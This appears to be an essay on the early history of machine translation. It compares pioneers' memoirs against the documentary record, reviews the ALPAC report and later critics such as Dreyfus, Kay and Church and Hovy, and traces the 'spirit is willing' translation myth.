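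Zouhar and colleagues collect passages that leading models get wrong, rather than measuring average quality. By September 2026 they had 3,456 examples in 109 languages, each with a rule that specifies which mistake the judge should look for. One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate and two leading models of 2026 all translated this into Czech with *sestry*, a word for female nurses. To avoid the mistake, a system has to infer from the record that the nurses are men, the kind of inference that Bar-Hillel's "box in the pen" example required. Contributors submitted the examples because models had failed on them, so the collection cannot show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary text.

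## What the pioneers remembered

In 1997, fifty years after Weaver wrote to Wiener, some of the people who had started machine translation met in La Jolla, California, to reminisce. Vasconcellos, a former assistant of Dostert's, chaired the panel. Eight people took part, and four others sent written recollections. Several of the participants had not seen one another for more than 30 years.

Three years later Hutchins published *Early Years in Machine Translation*, a volume of memoirs and biographies with 26 other contributors. Victor Yngve, Anthony Oettinger, Winfred Lehmann, A. F. R. Brown and the Booths wrote about themselves. For pioneers who had died, Hutchins looked for people who had known them well. Vasconcellos wrote about Dostert, Christine Montgomery about Paul Garvin, and Martin Kay about David Hays.

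Warren Plath compared these accounts in a 2002 review. He had worked on Russian grammar in Oettinger's group at Harvard, so he was also judging former colleagues and rivals.

### How they came to translation

Yngve was a physics student in Chicago, building instruments to detect cosmic rays, when he noticed that his circuits resembled those of the new computers. He thought such machines might help remove language barriers after the war. He asked about a job at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where Claude Shannon told him somebody at MIT was organising a conference. He also had an interview with Dostert, and thought he remembered Garvin showing him a card file for translating sample Russian sentences. This fits Dostert and Garvin's account of trying their rules with cards before Sheridan programmed them. Yngve started at MIT in July 1953, so Garvin must have had the cards at least six months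 before the New York demonstration.

According to a tribute by three colleagues, the Harvard Gazette's *Anthony Gervin Oettinger, 93* (2023), Oettinger arranged the seating at an honour society's dinners as a Harvard undergraduate and put himself next to Howard Aiken, who built some of the first computers. Aiken later handed him a memorandum about translation and said, "Here's a problem — solve it!" The story has probably been embellished, but other evidence supports the main facts. Weaver's memorandum, presumably the one Aiken gave him, circulated while Oettinger was a student. In the preface to his thesis, *A Study for the Design of an Automatic Dictionary* (1954), Oettinger thanked Aiken for proposing the subject.

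The same preface promised only rough translations for specialists. Five years later, the group had a dictionary of more than 10,000 Russian words from electronics and mathematics. *Research on automatic translation at the Harvard Computation Laboratory* (Giuliano and Oettinger, 1959) described it as already in use on scientific texts. Oettinger titled an essay that year *Automatic (Transference, Translation, Remittance, Shunting)*, which is how a simple machine might translate the Russian for "automatic translation". Because he had never promised much more than rough output like this, he had less to retract when he lost faith in the field.

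Dostert recruited Lehmann, who had worked on intercepted Japanese messages during the war and returned from a teaching post in Turkey in 1957. In *Early Years*, a memoir he wrote in 1998, Lehmann recalled that Dostert offered him $10,000 to work on German, when professors earned barely half that. He spent most of the first year planning and finding out what other groups were doing. The US Army then gave him more than $300,000, hoping to run translation on a computer called Moby Dick at its division headquarters. Physicists monopolised the university's own computer, so his staff tested their programs at an army base in Arizona.

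### Two views of Georgetown, and two of Cambridge

Vasconcellos remembered Georgetown as a well-organised project whose discussions only occasionally "got rather heated". Montgomery, who had worked there with Garvin, remembered "a set of armed camps" and weekly seminars full of secrecy and distrust. Each had reason to see it as she did, since Vasconcellos worked for the director, who had set up the competing groups, and Montgomery was close to a linguist who had left. Bar-Hillel's 1958 survey partly supports Montgomery's account, as he found four subgroups under Dostert, one of which would not publish its program.

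Several pioneers remembered Dostert's skill at raising money. Lehmann wrote that when funds ran low, Dostert called on Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, who told his staff to give Dostert whatever he needed. No document confirms the conversation, but ALPAC's table of spending shows that the CIA did pay for Georgetown's work until 1963. Dulles left the agency in late 1961, so if Dostert depended on him, he lost his patron about two years before the funding ended.

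Brown's chapter is titled "Machine Translation: Just a Question of Finding the Right Programming Language?" His colleague Michael Zarechnak described what Brown's language had changed. An earlier program for the Georgetown system went through the text fifteen times. Brown noticed that some operations concern a whole sentence, such as finding its subject, while others concern one word, such as choosing between its translations. By separating these, he reduced the fifteen passes to two, one for the dictionary and one for everything else. In 1993 he converted the system to run on personal computers. But Zarechnak had told a meeting in 1976 that translation quality had not changed since 1964, which suggests that machine translation was not just a question of finding the right programming language.

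Accounts of the Cambridge Language Research Unit also differ. Richard Richens, who had devised the punched-card trials with Booth, later designed an intermediate language for the unit called NUDE, which represented the meaning of a text as a network of "naked ideas". Karen Sparck Jones, who wrote the chapter on him, concluded that the unit never managed to translate with NUDE because it dealt badly with syntax. She mostly blamed the director, Margaret Masterman, who "resolutely eschewed help from syntax". Yorick Wilks was kinder to Masterman in his chapter, because he thought she was about 20 years ahead of her time in wanting computers to analyse sentences by meaning. These judgments are compatible, since Wilks was praising her ideas and Sparck Jones was describing what the unit got to work.

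### Yngve's search for a theory

Yngve blamed linguistics for his group's failure. In 1997 he recalled that the group's first successful grammar ran over the Fourth of July weekend in 1960. They tested their grammars by making the computer produce sentences at random, which exposed mistakes quickly. When the group got stuck, he moved to Chicago to find out why linguistic theory could not support machine translation. Three decades later, he had concluded that linguistics needed completely new foundations.

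Yngve (1982) had given a similar explanation earlier, in *Our Double Anniversary*. He told computational linguists that the difficulties of translation had exposed "fundamental inadequacies in linguistic theory", and that they should give up two thousand years of grammatical tradition. To show that he had long expected a revolution in linguistics, he quoted a paper he had presented in 1963. However, in that paper he stressed the "semantic barrier" above other obstacles, and a better theory of grammar would not have supplied the knowledge needed to cross it.

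Yngve's later career may have influenced this change of emphasis. In 1959 he had hypothesized that languages avoid constructions that make a speaker keep track of too many unfinished phrases. Noam Chomsky rejected the idea, and Yngve devoted much of his chapter in the 2000 volume to the dispute. By then he had spent more than 30 years trying to reform linguistics, about three times as long as he had worked on translation at MIT.

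### Who resented ALPAC

The pioneers' opinions of the 1966 report depended a good deal on what they had to lose.

| Person | Position in 1966 | Later account of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Lehmann | Ran the Texas project on government money | "Shameful", and the end of almost all research in the US and abroad |
| Montgomery | Was building a new system with Garvin at Bunker-Ramo | "Infamous", and the reason they never finished it |
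| Zarechnak | Had designed the main Georgetown system, whose funding ended in 1963 | Researchers who did not believe in machine translation had persuaded the committee |
| Yngve | Had left MIT in 1965 | Did not mention it in 1982 or 1997 |
| The Booths | Worked in Canada | Did not mention it in 1997 |

Oettinger, who had signed the report, had concluded that his group's methods alone would never resolve the ambiguities of language. He also doubted artificial intelligence in general, and later gave two of its critics, Hubert Dreyfus and Joseph Weizenbaum, a refuge at Harvard. He used to say that impartiality and expertise are both easy to find, but hard to find together. ALPAC had the same difficulty, since its two experts on machine translation, Oettinger and Hays, had already given up on it.

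Hays had a different kind of interest, because the committee recommended spending on computational linguistics, his own speciality. Kay, who had worked with him at the Rand Corporation, admired his part in founding the field's professional association and its international conferences. The association began in 1962 as the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics, and dropped "Machine Translation" from its name in 1968, two years after the report.

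The Soviet contributors disagreed about ALPAC too. Igor Mel'čuk and Rajmund Piotrowski blamed the report for the loss of their funding, but Olga Kulagina attributed the decline to weak state support and the difficulty of the problem.

Jonathan Slocum, who took over the Texas project in January 1979, was too young to remember the report but experienced its consequences. He wrote in *Later Years* that when he presented his first paper on machine translation in 1980, a husband and wife screamed at him for the whole question period. He believed that other language researchers blamed machine translation for cuts to their own grants. This explains the hostility better than ALPAC's conclusions do, because the committee had wanted the agencies to support their research.

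### Lehmann's memories and the record

Lehmann made the strongest claims about the report, and some of them are wrong. In his chapter of the 2000 volume, he wrote that none of the committee's members "were prominent in the field", a claim Plath called "remarkable". Two of those members were among the association's first officers, Hays as vice-president and Oettinger on the nominating committee. Lehmann was on the executive council, so he should have known both men's standing.

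Lehmann also exaggerated the damage. At Georgetown in 1989, he said that the Academy had "killed research and funding" in America and abroad, and complained that the National Science Foundation had since paid for studies of frog calls. But Lehmann's own project kept its government funding until about 1975, according to Slocum's *Machine Translation at Texas*.

In his 1998 memoir, Lehmann wrote that Air Force support kept the centre going until the German company Siemens needed its system. But Slocum's chronology has a funding gap of about three years before Siemens arrived in late 1978. By then the programmers and most of the linguists had left, and hardly anyone knew how to run the software. Slocum wrote a completely new program that kept the old name, METAL. He may have made the old project sound worse than it was, since he replaced it, but that would not affect the funding dates.

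Lehmann's account of Bar-Hillel is also misleading. He wrote that Bar-Hillel insisted on fully automatic high-quality translation, then became pessimistic and, not knowing how translation agencies work, treated the need for post-editing as a failure. But in 1951 Bar-Hillel had already ruled out accurate translation without human help, and in 1960 he recommended a partnership between a machine and an editor. Lehmann's complaint applies better to ALPAC, which refused to count post-edited output as machine translation.

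Two of his other complaints are more plausible. He wrote that institutions had diverted translation money to other work, which agrees with what Roberts and Zarechnak recalled about grants. He also wrote that misleading demonstrations had harmed the field, and in 1998 added that a "defector from Georgetown" had given one at a conference in Teddington, England, in September 1961. The conference took place on the dates he gave, but he did not name the person or explain what was wrong with the demonstration.

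### What the Booths misremembered

The Booths' recollections are the easiest to check, because the Rockefeller Foundation kept Andrew Booth's reports. In 1997 they wrote that he and Weaver had discussed translation in New York on 20 June 1946. They added that both men already recognised that code-breaking "in no way resembled language translation", since a coded message has only one correct solution. Hutchins (1997), in *Fifty Years of the Computer and Translation*, found no trace of this discussion. Booth did meet Weaver in June 1946, but his report on the visit does not mention translation. Several of his own articles date the conversation to March 1947.

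Weaver may have been thinking about translation by 1946, since he later wrote that he had pondered it for nearly two years before 1947. But if he and Booth had already rejected the comparison with code-breaking, it is odd that Weaver proposed it to Wiener in March 1947 and again in his memorandum of July 1949. Booth probably combined his memories of his two visits and added an objection he thought of later.

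The Booths were right that Weaver suggested translation as a way to win money for a London computer. But they remembered an electronic dictionary as the core of the successful proposal, whereas Booth's February 1948 report to the foundation describes translation as "a concluding example" of what the computer might do. Unless Booth also sent the foundation another proposal, they remembered translation as a more important part of his request than it was.

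They also recalled that they had searched the dictionary by repeatedly halving it from the start. The program compares a word with the middle entry, then repeats this in the half that could contain the word. With 10,000 entries this takes at most 14 comparisons. The Booths thought the method too obvious to publish until they discovered that several large computer groups were checking entries one after another. But in Richens and Booth's 1952 paper, a search of 10,000 entries takes up to ten seconds. That is far too long for 14 comparisons, which suggests that Booth was also planning to check entries one by one at that stage.

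A smaller mistake concerns Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen. The Booths wrote that their French-English program of 1980, which ran on a Commodore home computer, could resolve ambiguities such as "Chomsky's 'The pen is in the box.'" They named the wrong author and reversed the sentence. The reversal makes the problem much easier, because a pen in a box is usually a writing pen, the most common meaning of the word. A program could choose that meaning without any information about the sizes of pens and boxes.

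### Anecdotes, and the people who left none

The pioneers' memoirs are often the only source for how the work was done, though their dates need checking. Montgomery described a fault in Garvin's program that a research report would be unlikely to dwell on. Full stops in the equations of Russian articles could mislead the program about where a sentence ended. Sometimes the text overflowed its space in the memory, and at least once it overwrote the operating system. This stopped all work at the company whose computer the group was renting, and made the group "extremely unpopular clients". Bar-Hillel's papers give little idea of how he dominated a room, but Yngve remembered him at the 1952 conference arguing at the top of his voice until the other person's back was against the wall, with an "angelic smile" the whole time.

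Most of these witnesses directed projects or did research on them. The Hutchins volume has no chapter on Peter Sheridan, who programmed the 1954 demonstration, Ariadne Lukjanow, who claimed in 1959 that machine translation was an accomplished fact, or John Pierce, who chaired ALPAC, although many of the chapters discuss the committee.

The panel came closest to covering the junior staff when Roger Heller described the keypunching centre he ran in Frankfurt for Georgetown. The CIA had agreed to put it in Germany because labour was cheaper there and Dostert expected to find plenty of people who knew Russian, or at least its alphabet. Heller recruited mainly housewives who wanted to learn a skill, and found that knowing the alphabet made no difference. None of the 32 women and men who punched and checked the cards contributed a memoir.

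Post-editors and readers are missing as well. Lehmann defended post-editing as normal practice in any translation agency, but the people who corrected the Air Force's output might have disagreed, as many of those in ALPAC's trial did. The best evidence of readers' views remains Bozena Dostert's survey, which she published while scientists were still using the system.

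## Lessons later writers drew

Eleven months before the ALPAC report appeared, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used machine translation as evidence against artificial intelligence in general. Other writers have since drawn different conclusions from the same history, and some of these contradict one another.

### Dreyfus and artificial intelligence

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Rand Corporation, argued that research on intelligent machines kept following the same course, from dramatic early success to sudden difficulty. In chess, for example, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but in 1960 a program he had helped write lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. Dreyfus thought translation had the earliest success, Oettinger's mechanical dictionary of 1954, and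 also "the most unequivocal failure". He quoted Bar-Hillel's 1960 survey as evidence of the failure.

Much of the record supports this warning. The Georgetown team abandoned Garvin's 1954 codes within months of starting full-scale work, and Andreev's Indonesian-Russian system failed on a newspaper text chosen at random. *Commercial Applications of Natural Language Processing* (Church and Rau, 1995) still cited 1954 to 1966 as an example of the danger of excessive optimism. But the danger lies more in prepared samples than in small ones. IBM tried its statistical program on only 73 sentences in 1990, but these were new to the program, and the method went on to dominate the field.

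"Unequivocal failure" was also too strong. The attempt to match human translators had failed, but the Air Force, Oak Ridge and Ispra were all using machine translation regularly when Dreyfus wrote.

Dreyfus then argued that people do things digital computers cannot, such as tolerating ambiguity. He thought progress on the harder problems would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing model was the brain. Seymour Papert of MIT replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus treated a failure to imagine how an algorithm might work as a reason to believe that none could. The same objection applies to Bar-Hillel's claim that no "imaginable" program could translate "pen".

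In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus denied having offered a proof of impossibility. He had found that computers succeeded where only a few clearly specified alternatives mattered, and failed where nobody could restrict the problem in this way. Météo, with its five types of sentence, fits this pattern well. The language models of the 2020s do not, since they translate unrestricted text and run on digital computers. Dreyfus made a more defensible claim in a later essay, where he used the history of machine translation to doubt only that people would ever talk to computers in ordinary language "using current techniques".

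A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, so ten years of disappointment were no better a guide to the distant future than the early successes had been.

### Kay's case for leaving decisions to people

Martin Kay, who had moved from Rand to Xerox, thought that researchers had given the computer the wrong job. In *The Proper Place of Men and Machines in Language Translation* (Kay, 1980), he accepted fully automatic high-quality translation as an aim for science, which can learn from failures, but not for an office that needs translations. He described a government office where a computer mangled a text, editors repaired it with coloured pencils, and someone then typed it all again. The office had automated translation, the step that people understood least. The Air Force's figures support him, because the routine work of recomposition cost more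 than post-editing.

Kay's main argument was that it hardly matters whether a program is right 99 or 50 per cent of the time if nobody can locate its errors. Suppose a program chooses correctly between "he" and "it" for French *il* 90 per cent of the time. If it cannot flag the wrong 10 per cent, an editor has to check every pronoun, and finding and checking one takes far more work than correcting it. Errors also accumulate. If a passage requires seven such choices, the chance that all seven are right is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent.

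The costs of the Montreal aircraft manuals suggest that Kay exaggerated. Revisers had to check human drafts too, but revising the machine's drafts cost more than twice as much, so the number of errors evidently mattered a good deal. Météo supports Kay's view better, because it saved work largely by recognising the sentences it could not translate.

Kay proposed to start with a word processor. His "translator's amanuensis", which he said did not exist and probably never would, displayed the original in one window and the translation in another. The translator could point at a word and give a command to open its dictionary entry. If unsure of a technical term, the translator could put a provisional version in special brackets, and a later change would appear in every linked place. Eventually the program would also offer to translate whole sentences, with an option to pause so that the translator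 could resolve a doubtful pronoun. This was Bar-Hillel's partnership, except that the person worked during the translation instead of after it, so an early answer could prevent a chain of later mistakes.

Kay's forecasts were less successful than his design. He wrote in 1980 that machine translation "stands no chance of filling actual needs", though he made an exception for "very special circumstances", which presumably covered Météo. In *Machine Translation will not Work*, Kay (1986) added that anyone who took money to solve a pressing problem with machine translation was "either technically naive or dangerously cynical". But in *Concluding Remarks 2*, Kay (1989) praised Japanese companies for "obviously very viable machine translation systems", though he was closing a conference in Japan and may have said this out of politeness. Kay (1997) still wanted people and machines to share the work.

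Many translators still agree with Kay. For *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*, Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 translators in January and February 2026. The translators tended to favour using computer tools, including AI, but only when a trained translator used them and could check the results. Kay had argued that programs were unreliable, which is a weaker argument now that the best systems match agency translations in several major languages. The translators also had ethical and economic reasons, including the fear of losing their role.

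### Uses for bad translations

Church and Hovy (1991) pointed out in *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation*, which became a journal article in 1993, that many customers do not need a reliable translation. Kay had assumed that they did. Church and Hovy advised developers to look for a task that suited a poor system. The task should make economic sense, appeal to its users and leave to people the work they do better. Users should have realistic expectations and know what the system cannot do, and the work should lead towards a sensible long-term goal.

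A success rate alone is a poor guide to whether a system suits its task. One survey gave rates of 80 per cent for Météo and between 45 and 85 per cent for the Texas system METAL, but these figures measured different things. Météo's was the share of weather sentences that it handled without help, while METAL's was the share of correct translations in much more varied text.

Church and Hovy thought thorough post-editing was a bad task to choose for machine translation. In a Canadian government trial of a commercial system called Weidner, human translation was about twice as fast as the machine with its post-editors, and still slightly faster if one ignored the time for typing the text, running the program and updating the dictionary afterwards. None of the participants wanted to continue with the same texts. The program had put an unwanted French article before each name in a long list of crop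 varieties, and a post-editor had to delete them all.

Readers were easier to please. At the European Commission, 13 of 35 translators volunteered to correct Systran's output at four or five pages an hour for readers who preferred speed to quality. At Ispra and Oak Ridge, Bozena Dostert's respondents recommended the Georgetown system even though they judged 21 per cent of the text unintelligible and needed almost twice as long to read it as ordinary English. One reader admitted giving lower marks than he thought were deserved because he feared that praise would end improvements. Church and Hovy describe these translations as unedited, but Martha Gerrard did some editing at Oak Ridge.

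Choosing a task that makes the system look good is uncomfortably close to Garvin's choice of sentences for the 1954 demonstration. Church and Hovy admitted that there is "a fine line between realism and fraud", and they called the demonstration a "success catastrophe". They thought an easy task must also have real value, as translating weather bulletins into French did for Canada and translating sixty sentences about starch and copper did not. It is hard to judge in advance whether a task will meet that test. Aircraft hydraulics also looked like a narrow subject with plenty to translate, but the Montreal system cost more than human translators.

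Church and Hovy also supported Kay's plan. A Canadian research centre was building a simpler version for the government's 900 full-time translators, which combined an ordinary personal computer, a word processor and a database of terms on disc.

In 1996, Wilks, Church and colleagues wrote in *Statistical versus knowledge based machine translation* that many people in Ohio and Luxembourg used fully automatic translations "with apparent benefit". But nobody had yet produced fully automatic translations of indisputably high quality. People who argued about whether machine translation "worked" often meant different things by the word.

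### Money and the Cold War

The historian Michael Gordin pays more attention to who wanted the translations and who paid for them. Physics Today's *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* (2017) summarises his book *Scientific Babel*. According to a 1948 study, a third of non-English scientific papers were in Russian, but only 17 American high schools taught Russian in 1947. Many scientists thought that technical Russian was much simpler than ordinary Russian, with fewer tenses and a small vocabulary. This belief encouraged both language courses and machine translation. The organisers of a television course in technical Russian expected it to attract about 250 scientists, but it had more than 10,000 regular viewers.

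In this account, Dostert contributed relatively little scholarship but was gifted at winning federal grants for himself and the whole field. Kay (1973) had made a related complaint that some government agencies tended to favour proposals from the field's "lunatic fringe".

The documents support part of this explanation. Dostert had written a talk full of doubts in 1952, so he knew the difficulties when he made his predictions two years later. But Georgetown received its first grant almost two and a half years after the demonstration, which suggests that officials did not simply believe the newspapers. Oettinger's group is a stronger counterexample, because it also translated Russian with government money during the Cold War but promised much less. The Cold War explains why so much money was available and why most of it went to Russian, but not why some researchers promised so much more than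 others. Dostert probably wanted grants, but he probably also believed his predictions, since he spent years trying to do without editors.

The same demand also created a business in human translation. Earl Coleman's company, Consultants Bureau, translated Soviet scientific journals and paid its translators $4 per 1,000 words, a third of the usual rate. ALPAC estimated that the Air Force's raw machine output cost nearly twice as much, although Coleman's figure covers only the translators' pay. Gordin suggests that these translations helped English become the main language of science. A scientist in India or China could follow both American and Soviet research by learning only English.

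### Right in 1966, wrong as a forecast

Thirty years after the ALPAC report, Hutchins wrote that the committee had been right to be sceptical, because the translations were poor and did not seem to justify their cost. He also thought the report had convinced the public and other scientists that machine translation had failed, or was at best very unlikely to become useful.

The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", but did not call it impossible. For human-quality translation of general scientific text, this forecast held for decades. If "useful" means that readers found the output worth having, the forecast was already wrong at Oak Ridge and Ispra, and Météo proved it wrong for one narrow kind of text in 1977.

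The committee also misjudged where progress would come from. It considered the effect on linguistics by far the most important result of machine translation research and hoped computers would help linguists test better theories. But the systems that replaced hand-written rules began with IBM's statistical method, which relied on very little linguistics. Its mathematics came from Shannon, who had worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, as Pierce did. However, no computer of 1966 could have stored and processed enough translated text to try the statistical method.

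The field got its bad reputation from readers who took the ALPAC report as a verdict on what was possible, but the committee made some of the mistakes itself. In a short history for the Linguistic Society of America, Kay called the report "much cited but little read". He correctly summarised it as advice to move money from immediate practical problems to more fundamental ones.

### The whisky and the meat

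The best-known story about machine translation is almost certainly false. In it, a computer translates "The spirit is willing, but the flesh is weak" into Russian and back, and produces "The vodka is good but the meat is rotten." Hutchins (1995), in *"The whisky was invisible", or Persistent myths of MT*, found the story told as fact in a 1984 textbook on artificial intelligence and in a 1994 press release for a new translation program.

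Many people may have got the story from Harper's Magazine, which printed it in August 1962 and attributed it to Eisenhower's interpreter, Colonel Vernon Walters. In that version, the machine's translation read, "The liquor is holding out all right, but the meat has spoiled." Hutchins found no evidence of such a system and pointed out that the Americans wanted translations from Russian, not into it. He also found the joke in the February 1958 issue of a British linguists' journal, under the heading "Apocryphal".

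Hutchins traced a possible origin of the story to April 1956. After a lecture on non-arithmetical uses of computers, E. H. Ullrich suggested that newspapers might print machine translations for amusement, such as "the ghost wills but the meat is feeble". He had just complained about poor translations in the pre-war Paris press. Hutchins thinks Ullrich may have started the story unintentionally. The dates fit, but Ullrich's version has no Russian and no whisky, and he could have been repeating an older joke about human translators.

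Snopes' *Quality is the First Occupation* collects versions of the story. One, from a 1979 book, repeats the 1958 item almost word for word but omits the heading "Apocryphal". In a companion joke, "Out of sight, out of mind" comes back from translation as "invisible idiot". Andrew Booth called that joke old in 1963, and a 1999 version features the director of the CIA.

Early systems did make mistakes of this kind. The Ispra program produced "maritime piglets" for guinea pigs by literally translating a phrase that its dictionary apparently lacked. But such mistakes are among the easiest to correct, since each needs only one new dictionary entry. The joke shows little of the harder problems that stopped Bar-Hillel and Yngve.

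### The "first AI winter"

Many recent accounts connect ALPAC with the "first AI winter", a period when artificial intelligence lost funding and prestige. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 debate among researchers who feared a collapse. Histories of artificial intelligence more often date the first major winter from about 1974.

There is a reasonable case for applying the label "AI winter" to the 1960s. Dreyfus had treated translation as part of artificial intelligence, and Yngve had concluded that it required a machine that could understand. Public promises led to disappointment, an official report and the loss of grants, much like what researchers in 1984 feared would happen to them.

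The case against the label is stronger. The committee advised against practical machine translation, but it did not advise against artificial intelligence, and it wanted more money for computational linguistics. The Defense Department continued to fund artificial intelligence generously in the late 1960s. Membership of the main American artificial intelligence group roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973 and almost tripled over the next five years. These numbers measure interest, not funding, but they do not suggest that the field was in decline. Even in machine translation, the decline began before the report, and the Air Force kept paying. "A winter in American machine translation research" would be more accurate.

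Chechelnitsky and colleagues write cautiously that the report led to the first AI winter "in many accounts", and describe this as a cut in American funding for machine translation. They correctly report that ALPAC recommended computer aids for translators, but are less accurate in writing that it found the quality of post-edited translation insufficient. The committee rated that quality "fair", the same as the work of the Joint Publications Research Service, and objected mainly to the time and cost. They compare both European aids that ALPAC described to modern translation memories, which retrieve earlier translations of similar sentences. The comparison fits the Luxembourg system, which searched for similar sentences, better than the Mannheim system, which only looked up terms.

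Shorter accounts often contain bigger mistakes. The Academy only gave advice, and other agencies supplied the money, but a common version says that the National Research Council, an arm of the Academy, spent $20 million on machine translation and then ended its support. Systran and Météo both went into regular use well within two decades of the report, although Physics Today wrote that the field collapsed soon after it and that interest took another two decades to revive.
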